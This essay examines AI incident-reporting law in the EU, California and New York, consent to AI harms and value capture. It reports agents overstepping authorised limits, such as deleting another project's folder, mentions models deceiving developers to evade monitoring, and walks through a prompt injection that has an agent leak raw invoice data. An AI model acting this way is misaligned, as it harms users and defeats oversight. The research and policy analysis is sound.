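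Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Their providers have to report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. A personal assistant like Mara's probably isn't high-risk, since it advises her on what she can afford but doesn't decide whether she gets a loan.

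### When the EU's reporting duty begins

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published the draft that September. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the EU amended the Act in July 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

The amendments make it harder to say when the duty begins. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones most duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by their use, such as recruitment tools, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, such as lifts and toys.

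Article 73, which requires incidents involving high-risk systems to be reported, isn't among the postponed provisions and began to apply on 2 August 2026. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, so the reporting duty applies before the law has a working category of high-risk systems.

Another amended provision seems to settle the matter in practice. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Suppose a company starts selling a recruitment tool in October 2026 and discovers in March 2027 that the tool rejects applicants from one ethnic group. On the most natural reading, the company doesn't have to report this under Article 73, though the discrimination could still break other laws. The company could keep selling the tool after December 2027 without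 taking on the reporting duty, as long as it didn't change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

The amendments also change who receives some reports. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it will usually report to the AI Office, the regulator within the Commission, instead of a national authority.

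### Manipulation by general-purpose models

Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The 2026 amendments didn't postpone this duty. The European Commission notes that the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, not for the models inside them. The Commission refers providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that describes how they can show compliance.

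The Code names four systemic risks that its signatories must always assess. Three also appear in the narrower definitions of AI safety: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which the Code defines as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. To count, the manipulation must target large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The Code emphasises influence that builds up over many exchanges and that people can't reasonably detect.

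This comes closer to Mara's situation than anything in Article 3(49), especially in version 1, where she doesn't know about the score. She is only one person, but an assistant with millions of users could affect a large population. The word "strategic" is a bigger obstacle because it suggests that somebody is pursuing a goal by distorting people's beliefs. Even in version 4, the managers might say they foresaw the change in her without aiming at it.

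Assessing a risk is also different from reporting an incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines for reports, which depend on the kind of harm:

| Deadline | What the provider must report |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights |
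| 10 days | A death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights |

Manipulation isn't on this list. A company that follows the Code has to consider before release whether its model could manipulate people, but it has to report actual manipulation only if that leads to one of the listed harms, such as a serious mental illness.

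Companies may prefer to report an incident when they are unsure whether the law requires it. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI submitted although the AI Act may not have required it.

### Catastrophic risk in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known by its bill number, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to a very large harm. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, and it must arise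 from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers don't have to report every catastrophic risk. They have to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

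1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The threshold of 50 people limits the second kind of incident, but a single injury is enough for the first or the third. The fourth doesn't require any harm, so it is closer to what the OECD would call a hazard. This fourth kind excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it, presumably because developers would otherwise have to report their own safety research whenever it succeeded.

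The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests probably wouldn't qualify. No injuries were reported, and although the models entered other organisations' systems, Anthropic didn't say they had deceived it to get around its controls. Theft of a model's weights wouldn't qualify either if it led only to financial loss, unless the loss was large enough and arose in a way that fits the definition of catastrophic risk.

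The law defines property to include intangible property, which could include the value of a company's shares. But section 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code, which covers the duties above, excludes loss of equity value. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* (2025) shows the same exclusion in the chapter of the Labor Code that protects whistleblowers. So if a minor accident causes a developer's shares to lose $2 billion in value, that loss doesn't make the accident a catastrophe. The exclusion makes sense for the developer's own shares, but it covers everyone else's too. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another and erased nearly a trillion dollars in market value within minutes. If frontier models caused the same thing today, the fall in share prices would not count as property damage.

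Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also file reports. Large developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them. Other developers will therefore learn less from each incident than they could from a public database.

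### New York's rewritten law

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

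Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul had proposed a complete rewrite of the bill. Legislators at first refused to accept so much weakening, and their leaders then got some of it reversed. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it closely follows California's law in many respects. It replaces the old thresholds with California's definition of catastrophic risk.

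The minimum number of victims fell from 100 to 51 in a rewrite that reporters described as watering the law down. A lower threshold alone would make the law stricter, but a company's obligations depend just as much on which kinds of conduct count and what the company has to do about them.

### Sixty people and sixty million

Two invented cases show what these thresholds include and exclude. In the first, an unsupervised AI agent based on a frontier model breaks into a water company's control system and adds far too much chlorine to the supply, seriously injuring 60 people overnight.

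Suppose a model carries out a cyberattack without human oversight and seriously injures more than 50 people in a single incident. Under California's law, this is harm from a catastrophic risk, assuming the risk was foreseeable. If the attack injured only 45 people, it would miss the threshold, and the developer would have to report it only if it counted as a loss of control, a term the law doesn't define. Suppose instead that the model recommends the wrong dose of a drug, and 60 hospital patients are seriously injured after their doctors prescribe it. This wouldn't count as harm from a catastrophic risk, however many patients were injured, because bad medical advice isn't on the law's list of conduct. Under the EU's definition, one serious injury would be enough in either case, provided that the reporting duty applied to the system or the model.

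In the second case, 60 million people use an assistant like Mara's, and over several years they see less of their friends. Suppose the resulting loneliness raises each user's chance of dying in a given year from 1% to 1.001%. This would cause 60,000,000 × 0.00001 = 600 extra deaths a year, ten times the number of people injured by the chlorine.

These deaths don't count under California's law. They far exceed its threshold of 50, but they don't arise from a single incident, and encouraging people to skip dinner with a friend isn't on the law's list of conduct. They would still be excluded if the law had no threshold.

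The EU's definition has no threshold of 50 people and doesn't explicitly require a single incident, but it makes causation hard to establish. About 600,600 of the users die each year, and we assume the assistant causes 600 of those deaths, or roughly 0.1%. Any particular user who died would therefore very probably have died without the assistant. If the Commission's test applies to each death separately, every death fails it, even though the assistant caused 600 of them. Regulators could look at the total instead, as epidemiologists do for air pollution, but the draft guidance doesn't explain how to do this for an AI system.

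One category in the Act, "widespread infringement", seems better suited to a harm on this scale. It covers infringements that damage the collective interests of people in several countries, and the Commission's examples of such interests include public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. The Commission also notes that collective interests may conflict with individual preferences, so it wouldn't necessarily matter that the users were satisfied. But the company must have broken an EU law that protects individuals' interests, and under the draft guidance the infringement must also be a serious incident in its own right, so the 600 deaths would have to meet the same test again.

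If nobody died and the 60 million people only lost touch with their friends, the EU's definition would probably not cover the harm, unless the company had also infringed their fundamental rights. California's definition would not cover it either.

### Reasons for a narrow definition

Legislators had practical reasons for leaving out harms like this. A government has to tell companies what to report before it can punish them for failing to report it. A developer can usually find out whether an attack injured more than 50 people, but it would struggle to show that its product had weakened 60 million people's friendships. Two honest companies might reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Hochul made a version of this argument in her complaint about specificity.

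Regulators also have limited time. The European Commission says that restricting the duty to serious incidents performs "an important filtering function", because authorities would otherwise receive reports they didn't need to act on. California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller developers "behind the frontier" while warning the public about serious risks from the most advanced systems. It accepted that it might need further legislation if those developers' models became dangerous later.

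A narrow definition can still be unclear. According to DLA Piper (2025), companies have widely criticised the EU's definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined, which makes it hard to set up a reporting process. The term "loss of control" in California's law is open to the same criticism.

Other critics argue that the Commission's draft guidance focuses too narrowly on a single system failing on a single occasion. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes how pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market began to react to one another, and prices rose without any explicit agreement between the sellers. None of the algorithms needed to malfunction for this to happen, and an investigator who examined them one at a time might find nothing to report. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to recognise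 harm from interactions between systems and harm that accumulates over many occurrences.

The need for clear duties is a good reason to have thresholds, but it doesn't explain why the harm has to come from a single incident. A law could instead set a threshold for a rate, such as the share of users who show signs of dependence on a product. Once regulators had agreed on what to measure, a rate would be about as easy to apply as a count of injuries. But that agreement would be difficult to reach, and a legislature that wants a law this year may reasonably start with explosions and cyberattacks. Its definition then reflects what a state can enforce more than which harms are serious. SB 53 is compatible with that view, since it leaves developers' duties under other laws in place.

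From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend changes. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. The review doesn't have to cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", so it may lead the law to cover more companies but no new kinds of harm.

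## What consent does to a harm

The legal definitions of an AI incident mostly leave out whether the people harmed had agreed to the risk. The old legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, or "to a willing person, no injury is done", suggests that their agreement matters a great deal. Feinberg (1986) states the maxim in *Harm to Self* as "one cannot be wronged by that to which one consents".

"Injury" here means a wrong rather than physical damage. A boxer whose nose is broken in a fair match is in pain and would be better off if the punch had missed, but his opponent hasn't wronged him, because he agreed to the fight. Feinberg calls this a "non-wrongful harm". Harm in Feinberg's strict sense requires both a setback and a wrong, so consent removes the harm but not the setback. The comparative formula for harm doesn't include consent, so it gives the same result for the boxer as for someone punched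 in the street.

Courts don't always accept the maxim, even for boxers. In 1949, California's Supreme Court ruled that promoters who ran an unlicensed boxing booth at a carnival couldn't rely on a boxer's agreement to fight. Courts also look at exactly what the person agreed to. In a South African case from 1972, a passenger bet on an apparently illicit race between two cars on a country road and was badly hurt when the car he was in left the road at a bend. The court found that he had accepted the mechanical dangers of racing but not the drivers' negligence.

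### Which expectations a person gives up

The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill's theory of consent fits the racing case well. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes how Catherine Flick applied the theory to information technology, treating consent as a "waiver of normative expectations". People normally expect others not to cut them open, read their letters or record their conversations. A patient who agrees to have her appendix removed waives the expectation that nobody will cut her, but only for this surgeon and this operation. She still expects the surgeon to use clean instruments and leave her other organs alone.

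In version 2 of Mara's story, she gave up the expectation that nobody would score her weeks, but not obviously the expectation that the company would warn her of any serious effects it foresaw. If the managers in version 4 didn't tell her what they foresaw, her agreement to the scoring doesn't cover the change in her.

Pistilli and Trevelin think this approach could suit AI because it relies less on individual choices and more on clear limits that developers must respect. But someone still has to decide what people are entitled to expect. Surgeons have professional standards that patients can rely on without knowing them in detail. Few such standards exist for an assistant that suggests which friends to call, and a company that sells millions of these assistants may greatly influence what people expect.

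### Soft and hard paternalism

If someone agrees to a harm, preventing it may be paternalistic, which means interfering with people against their will for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains soft and hard paternalism with an example from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage, but would let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew.

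Feinberg defends soft paternalism and doubts that it's really paternalism. He imagines a man who is drunk and badly informed when he agrees to a dangerous proposal. The state may block the arrangement because the choice might not be his own. If the man agrees again the next morning, sober and fully informed, a soft paternalist has to allow it, however unwise it is, because the choice is now "truly his". If he then comes to harm, the other party hasn't wronged him.

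Safety rules can be paternalistic even though they usually restrict the company that makes a product rather than its users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of stopping manufacturers from making cigarettes in order to protect smokers who know the risks. Stopping a factory from polluting the air isn't paternalistic, because the people who breathe the air haven't agreed to the pollution. By the same reasoning, a ban on Mara's assistant would be paternalistic in version 2, where she knew about the scoring, but not in version 1, where she never had the chance to agree to it.

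Feinberg also argues that some rules only look paternalistic, and he quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson on duelling. If everyone would prefer never to face a challenge, but would feel bound to accept one to preserve their honour, a ban on duels gives people what they want. Some AI products could be similar, if people use them mainly because their colleagues do and would be glad if nobody used them. A regulator would need evidence that users feel that way before relying on this argument.

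### The conditions of valid consent

Soft paternalism depends on being able to tell when consent is valid. Medical ethics has three main conditions for valid consent: the person must be competent to decide, have adequate information and choose freely. Pistilli and Trevelin trace these conditions to debates since the 1970s. European data protection law also requires consent to be specific to a purpose and allows people to withdraw it at any time.

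Pistilli and Trevelin, of the AI company Hugging Face, argue that AI strains these conditions enough to create a "consent gap". They write about people whose data goes into AI systems, not people who choose to use an assistant, so only some of their arguments apply to Mara.

### When nobody can predict the outcome

Pistilli and Trevelin first argue that informed consent becomes impossible because people can't anticipate everything a model could produce from their data. For example, an actor who lets a company use recordings of their voice for audiobooks can't foresee everything a model could make the voice say, which might include hate speech or financial advice.

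That claim is too strong. A patient in a drug trial can't foresee every side effect either, but can agree to a described kind of risk within stated limits. The actor in the example agreed only to audiobooks, so using the voice for hate speech exceeds that consent but doesn't show that the actor was unable to give it. The difficulty is that a general-purpose system can do so many things that somebody has to set limits and enforce them. The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has negotiated agreements that give actors some say over how companies use their voices, though Pistilli and Trevelin are unsure how much these will protect them.

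Mara's problem with information is different, because even in version 2 nobody foresaw that she would come to live by the score, so nobody could warn her. That may have been the most important fact for her to know. Her competence couldn't help her weigh a risk that nobody had described, and her freedom to refuse helped little because she had no obvious reason to use it. A patient in a drug trial is in a similar position, but researchers monitor the patient and can stop the trial, whereas Mara may have only the assistant's score to judge how she is doing.

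### When the product changes

Consent can also go out of date. Pistilli and Trevelin mention people who let a voice assistant record them to improve the service, and learned years later that human contractors were listening to the recordings. They call the weakening link between an original permission and later uses "consent decay". The term describes well what happens when a company updates a product but keeps relying on the old agreement. An obvious remedy is to ask users again after a major change, or to give their consent an expiry date.

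It's hard to decide which changes are major. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It calls for research on when a single certification is enough and when a system needs continuous checks, and on how the duty to oversee an agent changes after someone updates it or connects it to new tools. The same questions arise for consent, since someone who agreed to let an assistant read their calendar hasn't clearly agreed to let it spend their money.

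A user's competence can also change, even if the product doesn't. A person may be well when they sign up and seriously depressed two years later. Feinberg's drunk man can reconsider the next morning, but someone who uses a service every day has no obvious point at which to reconsider.

People may also become less free to refuse over time, if rejecting new terms means losing a service they have come to need. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a 2019 decision by Germany's competition authority, which found that Facebook had abused its dominant position by requiring users to let it collect data about them from other websites and apps. They say that freely given consent is "nearly impossible" between consumers and platforms, but they also praise Apple's health features, which let users decide what data to share, with whom and for what purpose. Facebook's dominance therefore seems to explain the German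 case better than any general fact about platforms.

Their argument about withdrawal is strongest for training data. Once a company has trained a model on someone's data, removing the data's influence may require retraining the model. "Machine unlearning" methods make removal easier, but they work less well on very large models and can't take back images or text that people have already shared. The European right to withdraw consent may therefore have little practical effect.

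For users, withdrawal is usually more effective. A patient who has had her appendix removed can't get it back by withdrawing consent, but she can refuse another operation. Similarly, in version 2 Mara can stop using the assistant tomorrow, though this won't restore the evenings she missed. In version 3, if she left, she would also lose the records she can't move.

Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which a free choice limits later choices. For example, people who let companies collect their financial histories may enable a lending algorithm that later refuses them credit. But mortgages, marriages and employment contracts limit later choices too, and most people regard entering into them as a use of their freedom. Mill made an exception for selling oneself into slavery, because it would destroy the freedom that allowing the choice was supposed to protect. The autonomy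 trap is most convincing in cases that come close to this, where a person loses the ability to choose and not just some of the options. (Whether people can consent to having their values changed is a harder problem.)

### When other people bear the effects

A person's consent can meet every condition for validity while the harm falls on someone else. Mara can't waive the expectations of the old friend whose birthday dinner she skips, only her own. He may be competent to decide, but he never agreed to the assistant. Nobody informed him or gave him a chance to refuse, and he has no account to close.

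It doesn't follow that the assistant's provider has wronged him. Feinberg allows for "vicarious harm", where harming or corrupting one person sets back the interests of another who cares about their welfare or character. The friend might well care about what is happening to Mara. But that isn't enough for harm in the strict sense, because people don't normally have a right to their friends' company at dinner. He seems to have suffered a setback but not a wrong, like the boxer with the broken nose, except that the friend didn't consent.

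The people whose data goes into a system can have a stronger complaint. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites for its face recognition system without telling the people in them. Police forces then bought and used the system, but they couldn't consent on behalf of the people in the photographs.

### Approving every step of a forbidden task

AI agents make some of these problems measurable. An agent that uses tools such as email and file storage often asks its user for approval before an important action, so researchers can count how often people approve something that the user had forbidden.

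*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The request seems harmless because the user allows emails to the auditor and the file's name looks ordinary, but the file contains the raw data that the user said not to send.

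To find out whether a better approval screen would help, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer reviewed 12 requests, six of which broke the user's rules, which made 960 decisions in total. The results, published in November 2026, were as follows:

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
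|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the consequence-based screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteers had to judge for themselves whether this broke the rule.

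Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the extra benefit of organising it is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence-based screen reduced forbidden approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the screen may have made no difference. They didn't preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

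The volunteers with the best screen still approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests, even though they could see all the relevant facts. They were judging invented cases, so they may have taken less care than people protecting their own data. But half of the requests they saw broke the rules. Such requests would be much rarer in ordinary use, and people who approve harmless requests all day may stop checking.

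In *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., May 2026), only three of 16 users of AI agents said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. An agent allowed to search one folder for prices might later use the same permission to search the user's whole home directory. Li and colleagues call this gradual expansion "consent erosion".

The 16 participants then tried ConLeash, a program that offers more limited permissions, such as searching only one project's folder, and asks again if the agent goes further. Participants chose a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, against 13.3% when the only standing permission covered everything the tool could do. The lower figure is surprising given how many of them admitted using "Always Allow" to dismiss requests. They may have been more careful because they were in a study.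 With only 16 people, recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, neither percentage is much evidence about users in general.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions in which software developers had used agents at work, and counted 291 actions that went beyond what the developer had authorised. In one case, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another project. "Always Allow" would have caught none of these actions, an automatic mode in which an AI model judges each action caught six, and ConLeash caught 278. The comparison favours ConLeash, because its creators defined which actions counted as unauthorised, while the automatic mode is meant to catch actions that are dangerous in themselves. But it still shows that a standing permission is a poor guide to what a user agreed to.

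*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and systems, finds that commercial agents tend to offer only one alternative to constant permission requests, which is to let an AI model decide. Users can't always control how the model decides.

Software can also enforce the user's original rule without asking again. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues gave two small AI models tasks that contained attacks. Without protection, the models took forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs. A monitor that tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked actions that broke the rule reduced those counts to six and seven. It also blocked a few legitimate tasks, and it needs a complete record of what the agent has done, which real systems may not provide. Still, enforcing the user's original rule may protect them better than asking for approval at every step.

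A company shouldn't treat a series of approvals as consent to the result. The user who approved report.csv agreed to send a file, but had specifically refused to send the data in it. Mara's case is less clear, because she never refused anything. But she followed 156 weekly plans, and no one asked whether she wanted the life they led to.

### Consent in the EU's bans

The role of consent in the EU's AI Act depends on the harm. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, explains that the July 2026 amendments added this ban to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the consent must be "freely given, specific, informed,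 unambiguous and explicit", which closely matches the conditions in data protection law.

Here the lack of consent makes the practice a wrong. This ban doesn't apply if the person in the image has validly agreed. The amendments also ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material, with no exception for consent, presumably because a child can't validly give it.

The ban applies to systems designed to make such images. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that it also covers a general image generator if the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider hasn't taken adequate safety measures. A provider therefore probably can't protect itself just by making users promise that they have everyone's consent. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual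 AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission's draft guidelines on how the ban applies are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

Article 5's ban on harmful manipulation, which took effect in February 2025, applies even if the person consents. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) gives the example of an interface that uses deceptive or subliminal techniques to push people into buying something. A company can't make such an interface lawful by having customers tick a consent box. That makes sense if the manipulation influenced the decision to tick it, since the customer is then much like Feinberg's drunk man.

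But people can also agree to manipulation beforehand, while thinking clearly. Suppose someone who wants to stop gambling pays for an app that secretly changes what they see online to keep them away from betting sites. If they understood the risks and the app harms them anyway, Feinberg's principle implies that its maker hasn't wronged them. The ban has no general exception for such agreements.

Recital 29, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the Act, says the bans on manipulation and exploitation shouldn't affect medical treatment, such as therapy for a mental illness, that follows the applicable law and medical standards, including those on explicit consent. A therapist may therefore use techniques that would be suspect in a shop, but the patient's consent isn't enough unless the treatment also meets those standards. Mara's assistant isn't medical treatment, so her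 agreement wouldn't exempt it. Her knowledge of the scoring could still matter, because it is harder to call a technique deceptive when the provider has explained it in advance.

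## When a simplified measure replaces a person's own values

In version 2 of Mara's story, she agreed to the scoring with full information and could have left at any time. After three years, she judges her life by the score, so she would find it hard to judge the result. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes this kind of change and argues that it can be bad even for people who chose it.

### What counts as value capture

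Nguyen starts with a relative who had planned to see operas and have long dinners on a holiday in Europe with two old friends. The friends wore Fitbits to count their steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goal. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but the step count was clearer than the other things they cared about.

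On his definition, value capture happens when three conditions hold:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. They are immersed in a setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit version of some value, which is typically simplified, standardised or numerical.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

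None of the conditions for value capture depends on consent. Brainwashing would count, and so would willingly adopting an outside value because it is easier or helps someone fit into a profession. Nguyen says his criticism covers dominance "established knowingly and consensually".

His main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the effects of US News and World Report's rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, some schools specialised in legal research, some in corporate law and some in serving their local communities, so applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. The ranking formula depended mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates found jobs. Schools that kept to an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, and most gave the mission up. The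 administrators may only have been responding to pressure, without changing their own values. The students are a clearer case of value capture. Some wanted a highly ranked school because employers cared about rank, but most seemed to care about rank for its own sake.

A person can use a measure without undergoing value capture. Someone who wants to feel better in their body might aim for a daily number of steps, because "feeling better" is too vague to plan around. If they check after a few months whether the steps are helping, and change or drop the target if not, they are still guided by their fuller idea of health. Nguyen calls this using a proxy under reflective control. He suspects that many cases of capture begin this way. He has heard many people say they started wearing a Fitbit to become healthier or happier and realised years later that they had forgotten the larger goal.

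People can miss the change because they still describe their values in the same words. In what Nguyen calls application capture, a person keeps their stated values but uses the measure to apply them. For example, an academic might say throughout their career that they care about truth and understanding, but judge each article by its citations and the journal's rank, and start writing more articles like the ones that did well. Mara would probably still say that friendship matters to her, so a questionnaire about her values might show no change over three years, even though she now uses the score to decide whether a week went well.

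Version 1 fits the definition less well, because Mara has never seen the score and so can't reason with it. She sees the weekly plan instead. If she has come to think that a good week is one in which she followed the plan, the plan has captured her values. If she follows it without much thought, the assistant has taken over many of her decisions, but it's not clear that it has taken over her values.

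### Why it might be bad even with consent

Nguyen compares value capture to outsourcing, which is quick but gives people a standard product. His argument relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of how people arrive at specific values. They try a goal, find out what living with it is like, and adjust it if they are bored or miserable. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he at first tried harder and harder routes, as most beginners do. This made him miserable, so he began to look for elegant routes and climb them as delicately as he could. He then came home from climbing trips restored and happy.

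People who adjust their values in this way end up with values that suit their characters and circumstances, and their lives tend to go better. Someone whose values have been captured uses the measure as given, so they miss these benefits. Consent doesn't solve this problem, because agreeing to a value doesn't make it suit the person any better.

Institutional measures are especially likely to fit a person's values badly. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides, each large enough to support an average family. A hide was therefore smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could judge its proper size. A distant official needs a unit that means the same everywhere, such as the acre. Even a well-meaning charity needs measures like this to keep track of its work, so a bad fit doesn't require bad intentions.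 Fitbit users can't change how the device counts, and Nguyen compares adopting the values built into it to accepting a phone's licence agreement, which the user can only accept or refuse as a whole.

Warnings may not help much either. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to rise in the ranking, though no concrete reward depended on it. Nguyen thinks numbers are attractive because they are easy to understand and to justify to others, and because they spare people the work of weighing conflicting values. The full explanation Mara received in version 2 wouldn't have removed any of these attractions.

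An earlier version of the paper argued that value capture violates people's autonomy. Nguyen dropped that argument after reading feminist work on how autonomy depends on relationships with others, and he is still undecided about whether a better version would succeed. His published argument therefore depends on a claim about consequences, that people who adjust their own values tend to live better. This is plausible for a rock climber, but less so for someone whose adjustments always lead them to keep drinking.

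Nguyen also accepts that captured people can be wholehearted and energetic. If interest and satisfaction are signs of a good fit, Mara's satisfaction is some evidence that the score suits her. He could reasonably reply that she has stopped trying anything else and so has nothing to compare it with. But this shows only that she has lost a way to find out whether the score suits her, not that it suits her badly.

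### Two objections

One objection is that all values come from outside, since people get them from parents, religions and friends. Nguyen agrees, but says what matters is whether people later adapt them. A friend taught him to love jazz, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if he had still loved exactly the same things about it ten years later.

This answers the objection, but it makes "unmodified" hard to apply. Someone who follows their score every day except Sunday has modified it slightly, but it would be odd to say the score hasn't captured their values at all. Capture is therefore probably a matter of degree.

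The other objection is that clear goals help people with weak wills. People buy Fitbits, or learn languages with Duolingo, because they expect the points to make them do what they already wanted to. Value capture might then increase their control over their own lives. Nguyen doesn't deny these benefits or think capture is always wrong. He describes a trade-off between efficiency and fit, and thinks people see the gains more easily than the losses. A shared target may be worth the loss of fit when a society wants to cut carbon emissions or vaccinate people. He finds it much harder to see what people gain by all pursuing the same version of fitness or family life.

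A proxy could provide some of the same motivation without capture, as long as the person reviews it occasionally. But points may work partly because people stop questioning them. A dieter who can reconsider the target every evening will probably do so when tempted to eat. Reviewing it at fixed times, such as every three months, would be a sensible compromise.

### Who judges the change?

To decide whether capture has made Mara's life worse, someone has to choose which values to judge it by. Her present values favour the score, but the score has partly shaped them.

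Elster (1983) discusses a similar problem in *Sour Grapes*. In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. He is mistaken about the grapes, but he could have stopped wanting them without making that mistake. Elster calls a desire that has adjusted to what is available an adaptive preference. If only the satisfaction of desires matters, keeping the grapes from a fox who no longer wants them does him no harm. But as Elster points out, the fox dismissed the grapes only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

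Richard Holton explains in his preface to the 2016 edition that if people's desires could adapt without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying desires wouldn't favour any policy over another. Some adaptation is reasonable, however, such as when a Buddhist deliberately sets out to want less. The fox's desires instead change "behind his back".

In version 2, Mara's case falls between the Buddhist's and the fox's, because she chose the scoring but not its effect on her values. Her case also differs from the fox's because she could have gone to the birthday dinner. In version 3, where leaving the assistant would mean losing three years of records, she might also come to like it because she can't easily leave, which would be an adaptive preference in addition to value capture.

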